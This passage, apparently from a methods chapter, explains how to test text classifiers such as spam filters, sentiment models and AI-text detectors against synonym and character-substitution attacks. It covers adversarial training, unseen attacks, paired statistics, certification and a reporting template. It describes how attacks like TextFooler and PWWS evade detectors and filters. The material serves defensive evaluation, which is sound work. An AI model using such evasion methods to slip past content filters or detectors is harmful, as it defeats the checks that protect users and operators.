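| Binoculars | Compares word probabilities from two language models | 79.0% | 43.5% |
| MOSAIC-5 | Combines word probabilities from several language models, with no training on labelled texts | 74.5% | 22.7% |

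The best trained classifiers lost between 0.3 and 3.1 points, while the two detectors that rely on word probabilities lost about 36 and 52. Synonyms disrupt the method those two detectors use, whereas the classifiers could be trained to handle this particular substitution program. The results don't show how the leading entries would handle synonyms from WordNet, since every test text came from RAID's BERT-based procedure.

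The top scores are also less certain because the human test texts came from public collections, and the organisers had given entrants links to those collections. A detector that had memorised the texts could give them unusually low scores, so its threshold could be set lower and it would catch more machine texts. The organisers consider this unlikely because the test used only a tiny fraction of each collection.

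The second weakness is a difference in format. RAID's machine-written recipes had numbered steps, unlike its human-written ones. When the organisers removed the most obvious of these differences, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. Splitting by source can't prevent a detector from exploiting such differences, because they appear on both sides of the split.

### When the attack runs again

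A search-based attack responds to the trained classifier, which a contest with a fixed set of altered texts doesn't allow. If training has taught the classifier to accept "movie" for "film", the search program tries another word. Training therefore has to make the classifier more reliable across the whole range of permitted substitutions, which is much harder than correcting known errors.

Results from this stricter test conflict. Ren and colleagues reported in 2019 that training on PWWS texts made classifiers more robust to PWWS. Morris and colleagues added texts from TextFooler, or from their stricter version TFAdjusted, to BERT's training data and ran the attacks again. Neither addition changed the classifier's robustness significantly, even though TFAdjusted produces better altered texts.

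More detailed results come from Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, who trained classifiers with one source of synonyms and attacked them with others. They altered about 850 of the 8,500 single-sentence film reviews in the training data, and compared two ways of using the results. The ordinary way adds them as extra labelled examples. Their own method, SemRoDe, compares the lists of numbers that the classifier computes for original and altered texts just before it chooses a label. In its simplest form, training minimises

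L = L_label + λ‖h̄ − h̄′‖².

L_label is the usual error on the original texts, h̄ is the average list for the originals, h̄′ is the average list for the altered texts, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The penalty falls as the two averages get closer. It doesn't use the labels of the altered texts, which is an advantage if some substitutions have changed the correct label. But because the method only matches the overall averages, it could bring altered favourable reviews closer to unfavourable originals, as Formento and colleagues acknowledge.

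The next table gives accuracy under attack on 500 reviews. PWWS takes its candidate substitutes from WordNet, BERT-Attack from BERT, TextFooler from counter-fitted vectors, and TextBugger from GloVe vectors.

| Classifier and training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original texts only | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| BERT, TextFooler texts added | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
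| BERT, SemRoDe with PWWS texts | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT, SemRoDe with TextFooler texts | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| RoBERTa, original texts only | 24.0% | 33.2% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| RoBERTa, TextFooler texts added | 30.4% | 36.0% | 21.4% | 9.0% |
| RoBERTa, SemRoDe with PWWS texts | 53.2% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa, SemRoDe with TextFooler texts | 51.8% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 42.2% |

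Adding TextFooler texts in the ordinary way did not help BERT, consistent with what Morris and colleagues found, but it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by 9.4 points. Formento and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of two or three points mean little, but RoBERTa's gain is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 reviews. Whether adversarial training works therefore seems to depend on the classifier as well as the attack, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

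SemRoDe's gains hardly depended on the source of synonyms. BERT trained with PWWS texts did about as well against TextFooler as BERT trained with TextFooler texts. The classifiers can't have done this by remembering word pairs, because the candidate lists have little in common. Formento and colleagues measured their overlap by dividing the number of candidates two lists share by the number that appear on either. Two lists of 50 words with ten in common would have an overlap of 10/90, or 11%. The average overlap was 1.6% between WordNet and counter-fitted vectors and 10.4% between counter-fitted vectors and GloVe.

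However, the attacks used the same ranked search method in training and testing. When Formento and colleagues switched to an ordinary greedy search, a beam search or a particle swarm, the SemRoDe classifier's accuracy under attack dropped significantly, although it remained higher than that of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that training texts from a single search method lack variety. A test that uses a new thesaurus but keeps the same search method can therefore overstate how well the training protects against other attacks.

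The size of the gain also depended on how similar the attacked text had to stay to the original. With the usual sentence-similarity threshold of 0.84, SemRoDe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by about 25 points. With a threshold of about 0.96, it raised accuracy by 8 points, from 62.2% to 70.4%. Much of the larger gain may come from resistance to poor replacements, which matters less to a tester who has already removed them from the candidate lists.

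### Unfamiliar kinds of change

Training on synonyms might also help against attacks that don't use them. When an attack inserted characters into words, BERT's accuracy was 48.0% after training on the original texts, 45.8% after ordinary adversarial training on TextFooler texts and 58.8% after training with SemRoDe. When an attack inserted punctuation, the figures were 36.0%, 34.6% and 51.0%. Neither SemRoDe nor ordinary adversarial training had used texts with these insertions, but SemRoDe still improved accuracy against both attacks, while ordinary adversarial training made no clear difference.

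Salman and colleagues trained a spam classifier on two character-level attacks, one that inserts a visible letter into a word and one that inserts invisible characters, and tested it on seven others. They fine-tuned BERT on the original training data plus attacked versions of 10% of the spam, and changed no other settings. They compared this model with a BERT model trained on the full range of attacks.

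One of the seven unfamiliar attacks reverses the order in which text appears on the screen, but phones corrupted its control characters before sending, so the table shows only the other six. It gives the share of attacked spam that each version caught and the share of the possible improvement that training on the two familiar attacks achieved.

| Attack in the test | No attack training | Trained on two other attacks | Trained on all attacks | Improvement achieved |
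|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a space inside a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Deleting a character | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94% |
| Swapping neighbouring characters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Replacing "o" with "0" and similar | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | all |
| Replacing words | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | all |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 66% |

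Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of attacks but not fully between classes. The classifier trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points behind the fully trained one on the first five attacks, which they put in the same class as letter insertion, and 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters.

The gaps are less informative than they look because, even before this training, BERT caught between 94.1% and 97.2% of the spam under the first five attacks, which left little room for a large gap. As a share of the possible improvement, training carried over better to look-alike letters (66%) than to added spaces (50%), although look-alike letters belong to another class of attack.

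The study provides even less evidence about synonyms. It groups word replacement with attacks that change characters, where it fits poorly, and the classifier's score on word replacement rose by only two points, or about six messages in 300. Salman and colleagues also generated the altered messages before retraining, so the attack was not adapted to the retrained classifier.

Full attack training also raised the share of unaltered legitimate messages that BERT wrongly flagged, from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages were spam, about 95% of the messages the original classifier flagged would be spam, compared with 86% for the retrained one.

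### Human attackers

People who try to deceive a classifier not only replace words but also rewrite whole sentences and learn from one another's successes. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on software-generated attacks helps against attacks that people write.

One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a second passage follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In an existing collection, people had written second passages to fool a classifier, then to fool newly trained, stronger classifiers in two further rounds. Sinha and colleagues trained BERT on the human attacks from the first round, with or without software-generated variations, and tested it on all three rounds. TextFooler and BERT-Attack made their variations by replacing words, while ICE used a language model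 to write new passages in the style of the human attacks.

| Training data | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from the first round | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With TextFooler variations | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With BERT-Attack variations | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| With ICE variations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Word replacement lowered accuracy on the first two rounds and raised it by one or two points on the third. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so even with this gain the classifier did worse than chance on passages chosen to fool it. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that, on hate speech, word replacement helped a little with the round of attacks it was based on, but not with later rounds.

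Wrong labels may be part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it. When Sinha and colleagues checked 100 of TextFooler's inference examples by hand, only 51% had the correct label. In this task, changing one word can easily change whether the second passage follows from the first. However, a simpler method that imitated human attacks had only 39% correct labels, yet it raised accuracy to 39.1% on the second round and 40.2% on the third. Imitating human attacks seems to have mattered more than having correct labels.

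The experiment doesn't show how well the retrained classifiers would resist people attacking them directly, because the attacks in the later rounds were written before the retraining. Its task was also harder than sorting film reviews. Still, a developer who expects human attackers has good reason to collect some of their attempts, since the simpler method raised accuracy on the second and third rounds to about 36% with only 1,024 human attacks to imitate.

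In the hate-speech collection, half of the test entries came from writers whose work didn't appear in the training data. This also guards against a leak that a source-level split would miss, since a classifier may learn to recognise a particular writer's habits.

### Leaving out one attack at a time

A single reserved attack may be unusually easy or hard. Leave-one-attack-out testing reduces this risk by reserving each attack in turn. With five attacks, the developer trains five classifiers, each on four of the attacks, and tests each classifier on the attack left out of its training.

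Two further classifiers make the results easier to interpret. One trains on no altered texts, the other on all five attacks. If their accuracies on a given attack are A₀ and A₁, and the classifier that missed this attack in training scores A, then the share of the possible improvement that carried over is

(A − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀).

The last column of the spam table uses this formula. For look-alike letters, it gives (79.7 − 41.3) / (99.5 − 41.3), or 66%. The measure becomes unstable when A₁ and A₀ are close. For word replacement in the spam study, it gives 118%, a result due more to the tiny denominator than to the training. The report should therefore include all three accuracies.

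Leaving one attack out of training achieves little if a similar attack stays in. PWWS and TextFooler use different synonyms but similar searches, so training a classifier on one also exposes it to much of the other's approach. It is better to leave out all the attacks that share a thesaurus in one test and all those that share a search method in another, then compare the results. The SemRoDe experiments suggest that the two results can differ considerably.

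If training a large classifier many times would take too much compute, the tester can divide the attacks into two or three dissimilar groups and leave out one group at a time. A tester who can't retrain the classifier at all, as with a commercial service, can't leave any attacks out of training. The tester can still use a new attack, but shouldn't describe it as unseen unless the developer has confirmed what the training data contained.

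### Whether preparing for the test is fair

The argument for letting developers train on known attacks is that a test that forbids this would underrate the filter people actually use. Anyone can download TextAttack, and the operator of a spam filter would be careless not to use it. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* adds that most text sent to a commercial detector probably comes from a few language models and covers a few subjects, so doing well on a fixed list of conditions is valuable.

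Attackers don't have to keep to the listed substitutions. A spammer who finds that WordNet synonyms no longer work can try another thesaurus, misspellings or a complete rewrite. A high score on a known attack is evidence that the classifier resists that attack, and it becomes less useful as attackers switch to other methods.

A test on an unseen attack can also be unfair because a classifier may fail for lack of examples, even though its design could cope with the change. For example, BERT caught 41.3% of the spam containing look-alike letters before any attack training and 99.5% after training on them, so its low first score did not mean it was unable to handle such letters.

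The tester can check whether failures come from the training data by training the classifier on a few hundred altered texts from the training side and repeating the test. A large recovery suggests a gap in the data that is easy to fill. Continued failure suggests a problem that is harder to fix, as when BERT trained on TextFooler texts remained just as vulnerable to a new run of TextFooler. The result helps a developer decide what to do next, but it matters less to someone choosing a filter today, because spam gets through whether the cause is the data or the design.

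Since known and unseen attacks answer different questions, the report should give them separate scores. A classifier trained on WordNet substitutions chosen by PWWS, for example, needs at least five:

- accuracy on unaltered texts;
- accuracy under PWWS with WordNet, run afresh on new source texts;
- accuracy with the same search and a new source of synonyms;
- accuracy with WordNet and a new search;
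- accuracy with both a new source of synonyms and a new search.

An average over attacks would depend mostly on how many known attacks the tester included. For example, nine known attacks at 95% and one unseen attack at 41% average 89.6%, which doesn't match the result for either kind of attack.

An attack is no longer unseen once the developer acts on its results. If the developer studies the failures, changes the training data and runs the test again, the second score is for a known attack. Any later claim about unseen attacks requires a test with a new thesaurus or method.

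## Scoring and comparing classifiers

A tester attacks a classifier with PWWS on 1,000 film reviews. The classifier labels 920 correctly before the attack and 710 after it, so its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered texts) is 92% and its accuracy under attack is 71%. The attack success rate excludes the 80 reviews that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it is (920 − 710) / 920, or 22.8%.

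Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate, here 0.92 × 0.772 = 0.71. Comparing classifiers by success rate alone can therefore favour the one with lower accuracy under attack. For example, a second classifier with 75% clean accuracy has only 67.5% accuracy under attack, even if the attack succeeds on just 10% of the texts it labels correctly, compared with 22.8% for the first classifier.

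Another sample of 1,000 reviews would give slightly different scores. For a share p measured on n texts, the usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 71% and 1,000 texts, the margin is 2.8 points either way, so the interval is 68.2% to 73.8%. For the success rate, n is 920 and the margin is 2.7 points. A one-point margin on the 71% would require about 7,900 reviews.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all of 100 texts, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (roughly 3/n). The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of texts. A genetic algorithm makes random choices, so its score can change between runs on the same texts. The tester should run it several times and report how much the score varies.

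### Changes in both directions

A search-based attack usually skips texts the classifier already gets wrong, so it can only lower the score. A fixed-rate set alters those texts too, and some wrong answers become right. The next table gives a hypothetical result for the same 1,000 reviews.

| | Right after substitution | Wrong after substitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 850 | 70 | 920 |
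| Wrong before | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on the 1,000 reviews falls by 4.5 points, from 92.0% to 87.5%, but the classifier changes its answer on 95 reviews, or 9.5%. Of these, 70 go from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. If 70 had also gone from wrong to right, accuracy would have stayed the same despite 140 changed answers. The report should therefore give both counts as well as the two accuracies. The classifier loses 70 of its 920 correct answers, or 7.6%. Calculating this share from the totals, as (920 − 875)/920, gives 4.9%, because the 25 corrected answers cancel some of the losses.

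With more than two categories, a substitution can also change one wrong answer to another. This doesn't affect accuracy but is still a sign of sensitivity to wording, so the tester should count it separately.

The confidence interval for the fall in accuracy must account for the same reviews being classified before and after substitution. If b of the n reviews go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With n = 1,000, b = 70 and c = 25, accuracy falls by 4.5 points with a margin of 1.9, so the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 6.4 points.

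### Comparing two classifiers on the same texts

Suppose classifier A has 71% accuracy under attack and classifier B has 68%, both on the same 1,000 source texts. Their separate intervals overlap, but this doesn't establish a tie. Both classifiers get most of the easy texts right and most of the hard ones wrong, and those shared results don't help determine which classifier is better.

McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the two classifiers differ. If 90 texts are right only for A and 60 only for B, the statistic is

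(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0.

If the classifiers were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 6.0 about 1.4% of the time, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. A leads by 3.0 points, and the formula for paired changes gives an interval from 0.6 to 5.4 points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would widen the interval to between −1.0 and 7.0 points, which includes zero and so would not show that A is better.

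The test also works when the attack produces different altered texts for A and B. The tester pairs the results by source text and records whether each classifier withstood the attack against it. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer, because the 3.84 threshold is an approximation.

Comparing every pair of ten classifiers takes 45 tests. Even if all ten were equally robust, about two tests on average would be significant at the 5% threshold. To limit these false positives, the tester can choose a few comparisons in advance or divide the threshold by the number of tests.

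### Several versions of one source text

If a tester makes five altered versions of each of 200 source texts, the 1,000 results are not independent, because versions of the same text share a correct label and most of their words. For example, a classifier that relies on "great" to label a film review will probably fail on every version that replaces "great".

If results for versions of the same source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent texts, where m is the number of versions per source. For five versions and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 texts carry as much information as about 333 independent ones. At 71% accuracy, this raises the margin of error from 2.8 to 4.9 percentage points. If all five versions always gave the same result, the margin would be 6.3 points, the same as for the 200 sources alone.

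The tester doesn't need to know ρ, because resampling by source accounts for it:

1. Draw 200 source texts at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all five versions each time a source is drawn, and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Use the values at 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through the list as the ends of the interval.

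To compare two classifiers, the program calculates the difference between their accuracies in each draw, using the same sources for both. This method replaces McNemar's test, which assumes independent texts. Each draw should include or exclude near-duplicate sources, such as copies of one spam message, as a group.

### A frozen set or new attacks

A frozen attack set gives every classifier the same altered texts, so a difference in scores can't come from one classifier getting harder texts. Reusing the set also takes little compute. A regenerated attack runs again for each classifier and searches for that classifier's own weaknesses. Fixed-rate sets are well suited to freezing, but search-based attacks are better regenerated because a text that fools one classifier may be easy for another.

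A fixed set of altered texts chosen because one of the classifiers misclassified them is the worst test set for a comparison. Suppose classifiers A and B each misclassify 10% of altered texts and their errors are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the texts that A misclassified, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally robust. Real classifiers share some errors, so B would score below 90%, and a classifier closely related to A would probably score lower still.

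Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four collections of inference and common-sense questions. They filtered out questions rather than replacing words. Their program trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the texts, then removed the questions those classifiers usually answered correctly. The remaining questions were hard for every model. When they filtered with one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45% on an inference collection where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering.

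The filtering also changed the rankings. Almost every model fell, usually by several places, when the tester used it as the filter, and none rose. Some of the changes in rank were noise, since all the scores on the hardest sets were between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few answers to change a model's rank. The filtering model's drop is better evidence of bias because it was so consistent.

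Phang and colleagues found weaker signs of the same bias in questions that people had written to fool a model. In two rounds of one collection, most models scored about as well as random guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, which the writers had been trying to fool, scored markedly worse. This evidence is limited because human writers had targeted only two of the models in the study.

Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A word-substitution set selected for failures has a similar problem, because a text whose correct label has changed is especially likely to produce an apparent error. Selecting texts with several classifiers would spread the bias among them but would not remove the doubtful labels. A better frozen set keeps every altered text, including those that fooled no classifier, or contains texts made using only classifiers outside the comparison.

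### Transfer at a fixed rate

An attack transfers when texts made to fool one classifier also fool another. Transfer matters when attackers can't query the real filter and have to practise on a substitute. Ren and colleagues tested it by attacking a word-level CNN on IMDB reviews and giving the altered texts to three other classifiers: the same CNN with an extra layer, one that used pretrained GloVe word vectors, and a bidirectional LSTM.

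PWWS changed only 3.8% of the words in these reviews, while competing attacks changed far more. Its texts were slightly less effective than theirs against the extended CNN and the LSTM. When Ren and colleagues fixed the substitution rate at 10% for every attack, the PWWS texts lowered the other classifiers' accuracy significantly more than the competing texts did.

The fixed rate makes this comparison fairer, and the result suggests that PWWS finds words that matter to all four classifiers. But the classifiers were closely related and were trained on the same reviews, so the result may not extend to a large language model. Equal rates also don't guarantee equal damage to meaning, and PWWS often picks synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

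A transfer test needs a control, because replacing 10% of the words will cause some errors however the substitutes are chosen. If classifier B loses 12 points on texts altered to fool classifier A, and 4 points on texts with random synonyms at the same rate, then targeting A accounts for about 8 points of B's loss.

### Equal limits for regenerated attacks

When an attack runs separately against each classifier, the tester has to give it the same resources each time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, built a benchmark of defences around this principle. They trained BERT classifiers with ten existing defences and one of their own, then attacked them under four shared limits:

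- at most 50 candidates per word;
- at most 30% of the words changed in AG News stories, which averaged 44 words, and 10% in IMDB reviews, which averaged 208;
- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 according to the Universal Sentence Encoder;
- at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for an average news story.

They chose the first two limits by raising them step by step. On AG News, for example, accuracy under attack hardly fell further once each word had 50 candidates. The table gives some of their results on 1,000 news stories.

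| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| SAFER: averages over copies with random synonyms | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK: averages over copies with hidden words | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++: shifts word vectors during training | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

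FreeLB++, the new defence, did best against two of the attacks, but RanMASK beat it by almost eight points under BERT-Attack. A benchmark with only one attack would not have shown this reversal. Equal similarity limits make the comparison fair, but some altered texts may still be invalid because sentence encoders miss many bad replacements.

Li and colleagues also withheld the attackers' synonym lists from the defences. When they gave SAFER the attackers' list, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences gained 10.8 and 16.2 points with the list. Comparing defences would therefore be misleading if only some of them had the list.

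Copying scores from other papers can make a comparison unreliable because the test conditions may differ. A table of IMDB results in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* lists accuracy under TextFooler as 90.6% for the paper's own defence and 45.3% for FreeLB++. The FreeLB++ figure matches Li and colleagues' result under their limits, while the paper's own test used TextFooler's default settings. The same table lists SAFER at 9.5%, although it scored 39.5% in the benchmark. If test conditions can change one defence's score by 30 points, the gap between 90.6% and 45.3% doesn't reliably measure the new method's advantage.

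### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that the classifier withstood the versions the program tried, and other allowed versions might still fool it. A classifier's worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which it labels every allowed version correctly. Accuracy measured under any attack that stays within the allowed substitutions is an upper bound on this figure, because a better search could find more failures but could not remove the ones already found.

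Sometimes a search fails because the classifier gives it too little information. SAFER can combine its results for the altered copies by averaging their scores or by counting each copy's predicted label as a vote. In Li and colleagues' tests on news stories, switching from averaging to voting raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. The votes were often nearly unanimous, so a single replacement seldom changed the totals, and TextFooler couldn't identify which replacements were helping. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when researchers compare defences. An attack designed for classifiers that return only a label would be a fairer test of the voting version.

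For short texts with short candidate lists, the tester can sometimes check every version. A classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second would get through the film review's 390,625 versions in about six and a half minutes. Longer texts need another method. *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization* (Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto, 2022) expresses the search as linear equations and inequalities. The variable bᵢⱼ is 1 if the program replaces word i with its candidate j, and 0 otherwise. A solver finds the smallest number of replacements that changes the classifier's answer.

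The exact method took a few seconds per text, but it worked only for a very small network that represented each word with two numbers. It and TextFooler gave the same accuracy under attack, 28.0% on single-sentence reviews and 0% on IMDB. TextFooler found a failure wherever one existed, but it often changed more words than necessary. In "it's a charming and often affecting journey", it replaced four words, while the exact method needed three. With a limit of three words, TextFooler could have missed a failure, and the classifier would have wrongly appeared safe on that text.

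The smallest number of replacements is also a useful score because it can show improvement even when accuracy under attack doesn't change. On IMDB, adversarial training left accuracy under attack at 0%, but it raised the average minimum from 4.81 words to 5.86 when the training used TextFooler's texts and to 7.28 when it used texts from the exact method.

### Certified accuracy

Certification gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Ye and colleagues, who developed SAFER, call a classifier f certified robust on a text X with correct label y if

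y = f(X) = f(X′) for every X′ in S_X,

where S_X contains all versions that the synonym lists and the ceiling on changed words allow. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which a method can prove this. For the same classifier, texts and allowed substitutions,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If the two outer figures are 40% and 71%, the true worst case lies between them. A text without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof method may be too weak to certify it.

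SAFER avoids checking every version by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of related words, and returns the most common label among the copies. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the random copies hardly change, because the two words have similar lists. Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's list that also appears in the list of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, the share of copies with a given label can change by at most q = 1 − q₁q₂…q_L, where L is the number of words. SAFER certifies the text if the correct label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q.

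For the film review, suppose the overlap is 98% for each of the eight eligible words and 100% for the rest. Then q = 1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.15, and the correct label must lead by more than 0.30. If 90% of the copies are classified as positive and 10% as negative, the lead is 0.80 and the review is certified. With an overlap of 90%, the required lead would be 1.14, which is impossible. Ye and colleagues keep the overlap high by using the same list for every word in a cluster of linked synonyms, if the cluster has fewer than 100 words.

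Certified accuracy for BERT on IMDB was 87.35%, while ordinary BERT scored 20.1% under TextFooler. The certificate applies to the classifier that combines BERT's predictions on many copies of the text, not to BERT alone. It is estimated from a sample of copies, so it has a small, preset chance of error, such as 1%. Longer word lists make the classifier steadier but obscure the text's meaning. For a CNN, certified accuracy rose from 65.6% with lists of 20 words to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 65.1% with 1,000.

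A certificate covers only the synonyms on its list. This helps explain why SAFER had a certified accuracy of 87.35% in one study but an accuracy of 39.5% under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacks used other synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) extends the approach to large language models, using random masking and replacement to certify them.

### The 2026 S-GBT results

*S-GBT* instead limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change. Replacing a word changes the numbers that represent it. If a single input number changes by δ, an output changes by at most M|δ| + ½Tδ², where M is the output's steepest slope and T is its greatest curvature. With M = 2, T = 4 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22. The full formula adds such terms over all input numbers and pairs of them. Training penalises large values of M and T.

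The proof is sound, but the second term doesn't tighten the guarantee. M already limits the slope everywhere, so M|δ| is a valid bound by itself, as *Bridging Robustness and Generalization* showed for an earlier method called GBM. Adding a positive term can only loosen the bound. Any benefit must come from how the curvature penalty affects training.

*S-GBT* reports gains of up to 23.4 points in "certified robust accuracy". The underlying figures are accuracies under attack by PWWS, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm, so they are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, not certificates. Unusually, the tests included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so the reported accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy. Multiplying the reported figure by clean accuracy gives an estimate of accuracy under attack for all texts.

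| Texts and classifier | S-GBT: clean accuracy | S-GBT: reported under PWWS | S-GBT: estimate for all texts | GBM: reported under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Yahoo Answers, CNN | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% |
| Yahoo Answers, two-way LSTM | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% | 67.0% |

The GBM figures are the same as in the earlier paper, which describes its test texts as a random sample and doesn't mention removing wrong answers. If that sample included them, S-GBT did worse than GBM in all four cases, and its 23.4-point gain for the Yahoo CNN under the particle swarm would become a loss of about ten points. If GBM's figures also left out the wrong answers, S-GBT would still be ahead in three of the four cases. Determining which defence is better would require testing both on the same texts with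 the same denominator.

### RobTest: averages and worst cases

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose a protocol that reports several scores instead of one. Their toolkit, RobTest, covers eight kinds of change, including typing errors, synonyms from WordNet and HowNet, altered word endings and irrelevant added sentences. It makes each kind of change either by fixed rules or by using the classifier's scores to find important words, and repeats the test at rates from 5% to 60%.

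Chen and colleagues used 1,000 source texts per collection and made at least 100 altered versions of each at every rate. The average score is the share of versions that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the sources. The worst-case score is the share of sources for which the classifier labels every version correctly. The two scores can differ widely. When rules added typing errors to 5% of the characters in film reviews, RoBERTa's average score was 90.1% and its worst-case score was 35.5%.

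The worst-case score depends on the number of versions of each source. With 100 versions per source, a classifier with an independent 99% chance of labelling each version correctly would get them all right for only 37% of sources. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of versions per source. In the typing-error test, random changes produced a lower worst-case score than guided ones, 35.5% against 66.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guided attack covered fewer possibilities because it altered only the important words.

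RobTest combines the scores for different rates into one. It starts with the score at the highest rate, θ₁, sets V₁ = θ₁, and works down through the rates with

Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

With β = 0.5, the score at the lowest rate gets half the weight, the next gets a quarter, and so on. Chen and colleagues want to favour low rates because lightly altered texts are more often valid. A smaller β favours low rates more strongly, and at β = 0.2 the lowest rate gets 80% of the weight. Chen and colleagues incorrectly write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts.

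The weighting doesn't solve the validity problem for synonyms. Three annotators judged 50 successful attacks at each of several rates. They accepted 44% of the synonym attacks at a rate of 5%, 32% at 10% and 14% at 50%, so more than half of the apparent failures were invalid even at the lowest rate. But they accepted at least 98% of the texts with altered word endings at every rate. A tester can use RobTest's separate average and worst-case scores, but should also publish the whole curve and the share of valid attacks at each rate, because the combined score shows neither.

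### A reporting template

The following template brings the scores together, with hypothetical figures for classifier A. All margins are 95% intervals.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Test texts | 1,000 film reviews, one altered version per review in each test, no overlap with training |
| Clean accuracy | 92.0% ± 1.7 points |
| Fixed-rate accuracy | 87.5% ± 2.0 points; 70 answers became wrong and 25 became right |
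| Substitution rate | 10% of eligible words; median 4.6% of all words |
| Validity of the fixed-rate set | Judges accepted 92 of 100 texts (85% to 96%) |
| Known attack | PWWS with WordNet, run again on this classifier: accuracy 71.0% ± 2.8 points, success rate 22.8% ± 2.7 points |
| Unseen attack | Beam search with candidates from BERT: accuracy 58.0% ± 3.1 points |
| Validity of successful attacks | Judges accepted 70 of 100 for PWWS and 55 of 100 for beam search |
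| Limits on both attacks | 10% of all words, 50 candidates per word, a stated similarity threshold, 50 queries per word of text |
| Certified accuracy | Not measured; if measured, name the synonym list and the ceiling |
| Comparison with classifier B | A leads by 3.0 points under PWWS (0.6 to 5.4); McNemar's statistic 6.0 |

The tester should repeat the fixed-rate and validity rows for every rate in the series, and the attack rows for every known and unseen attack. If the set contains several versions of each source, the intervals should come from resampling by source. Publishing each classifier's result for every source text, alongside the template, lets other testers run paired comparisons with future classifiers.
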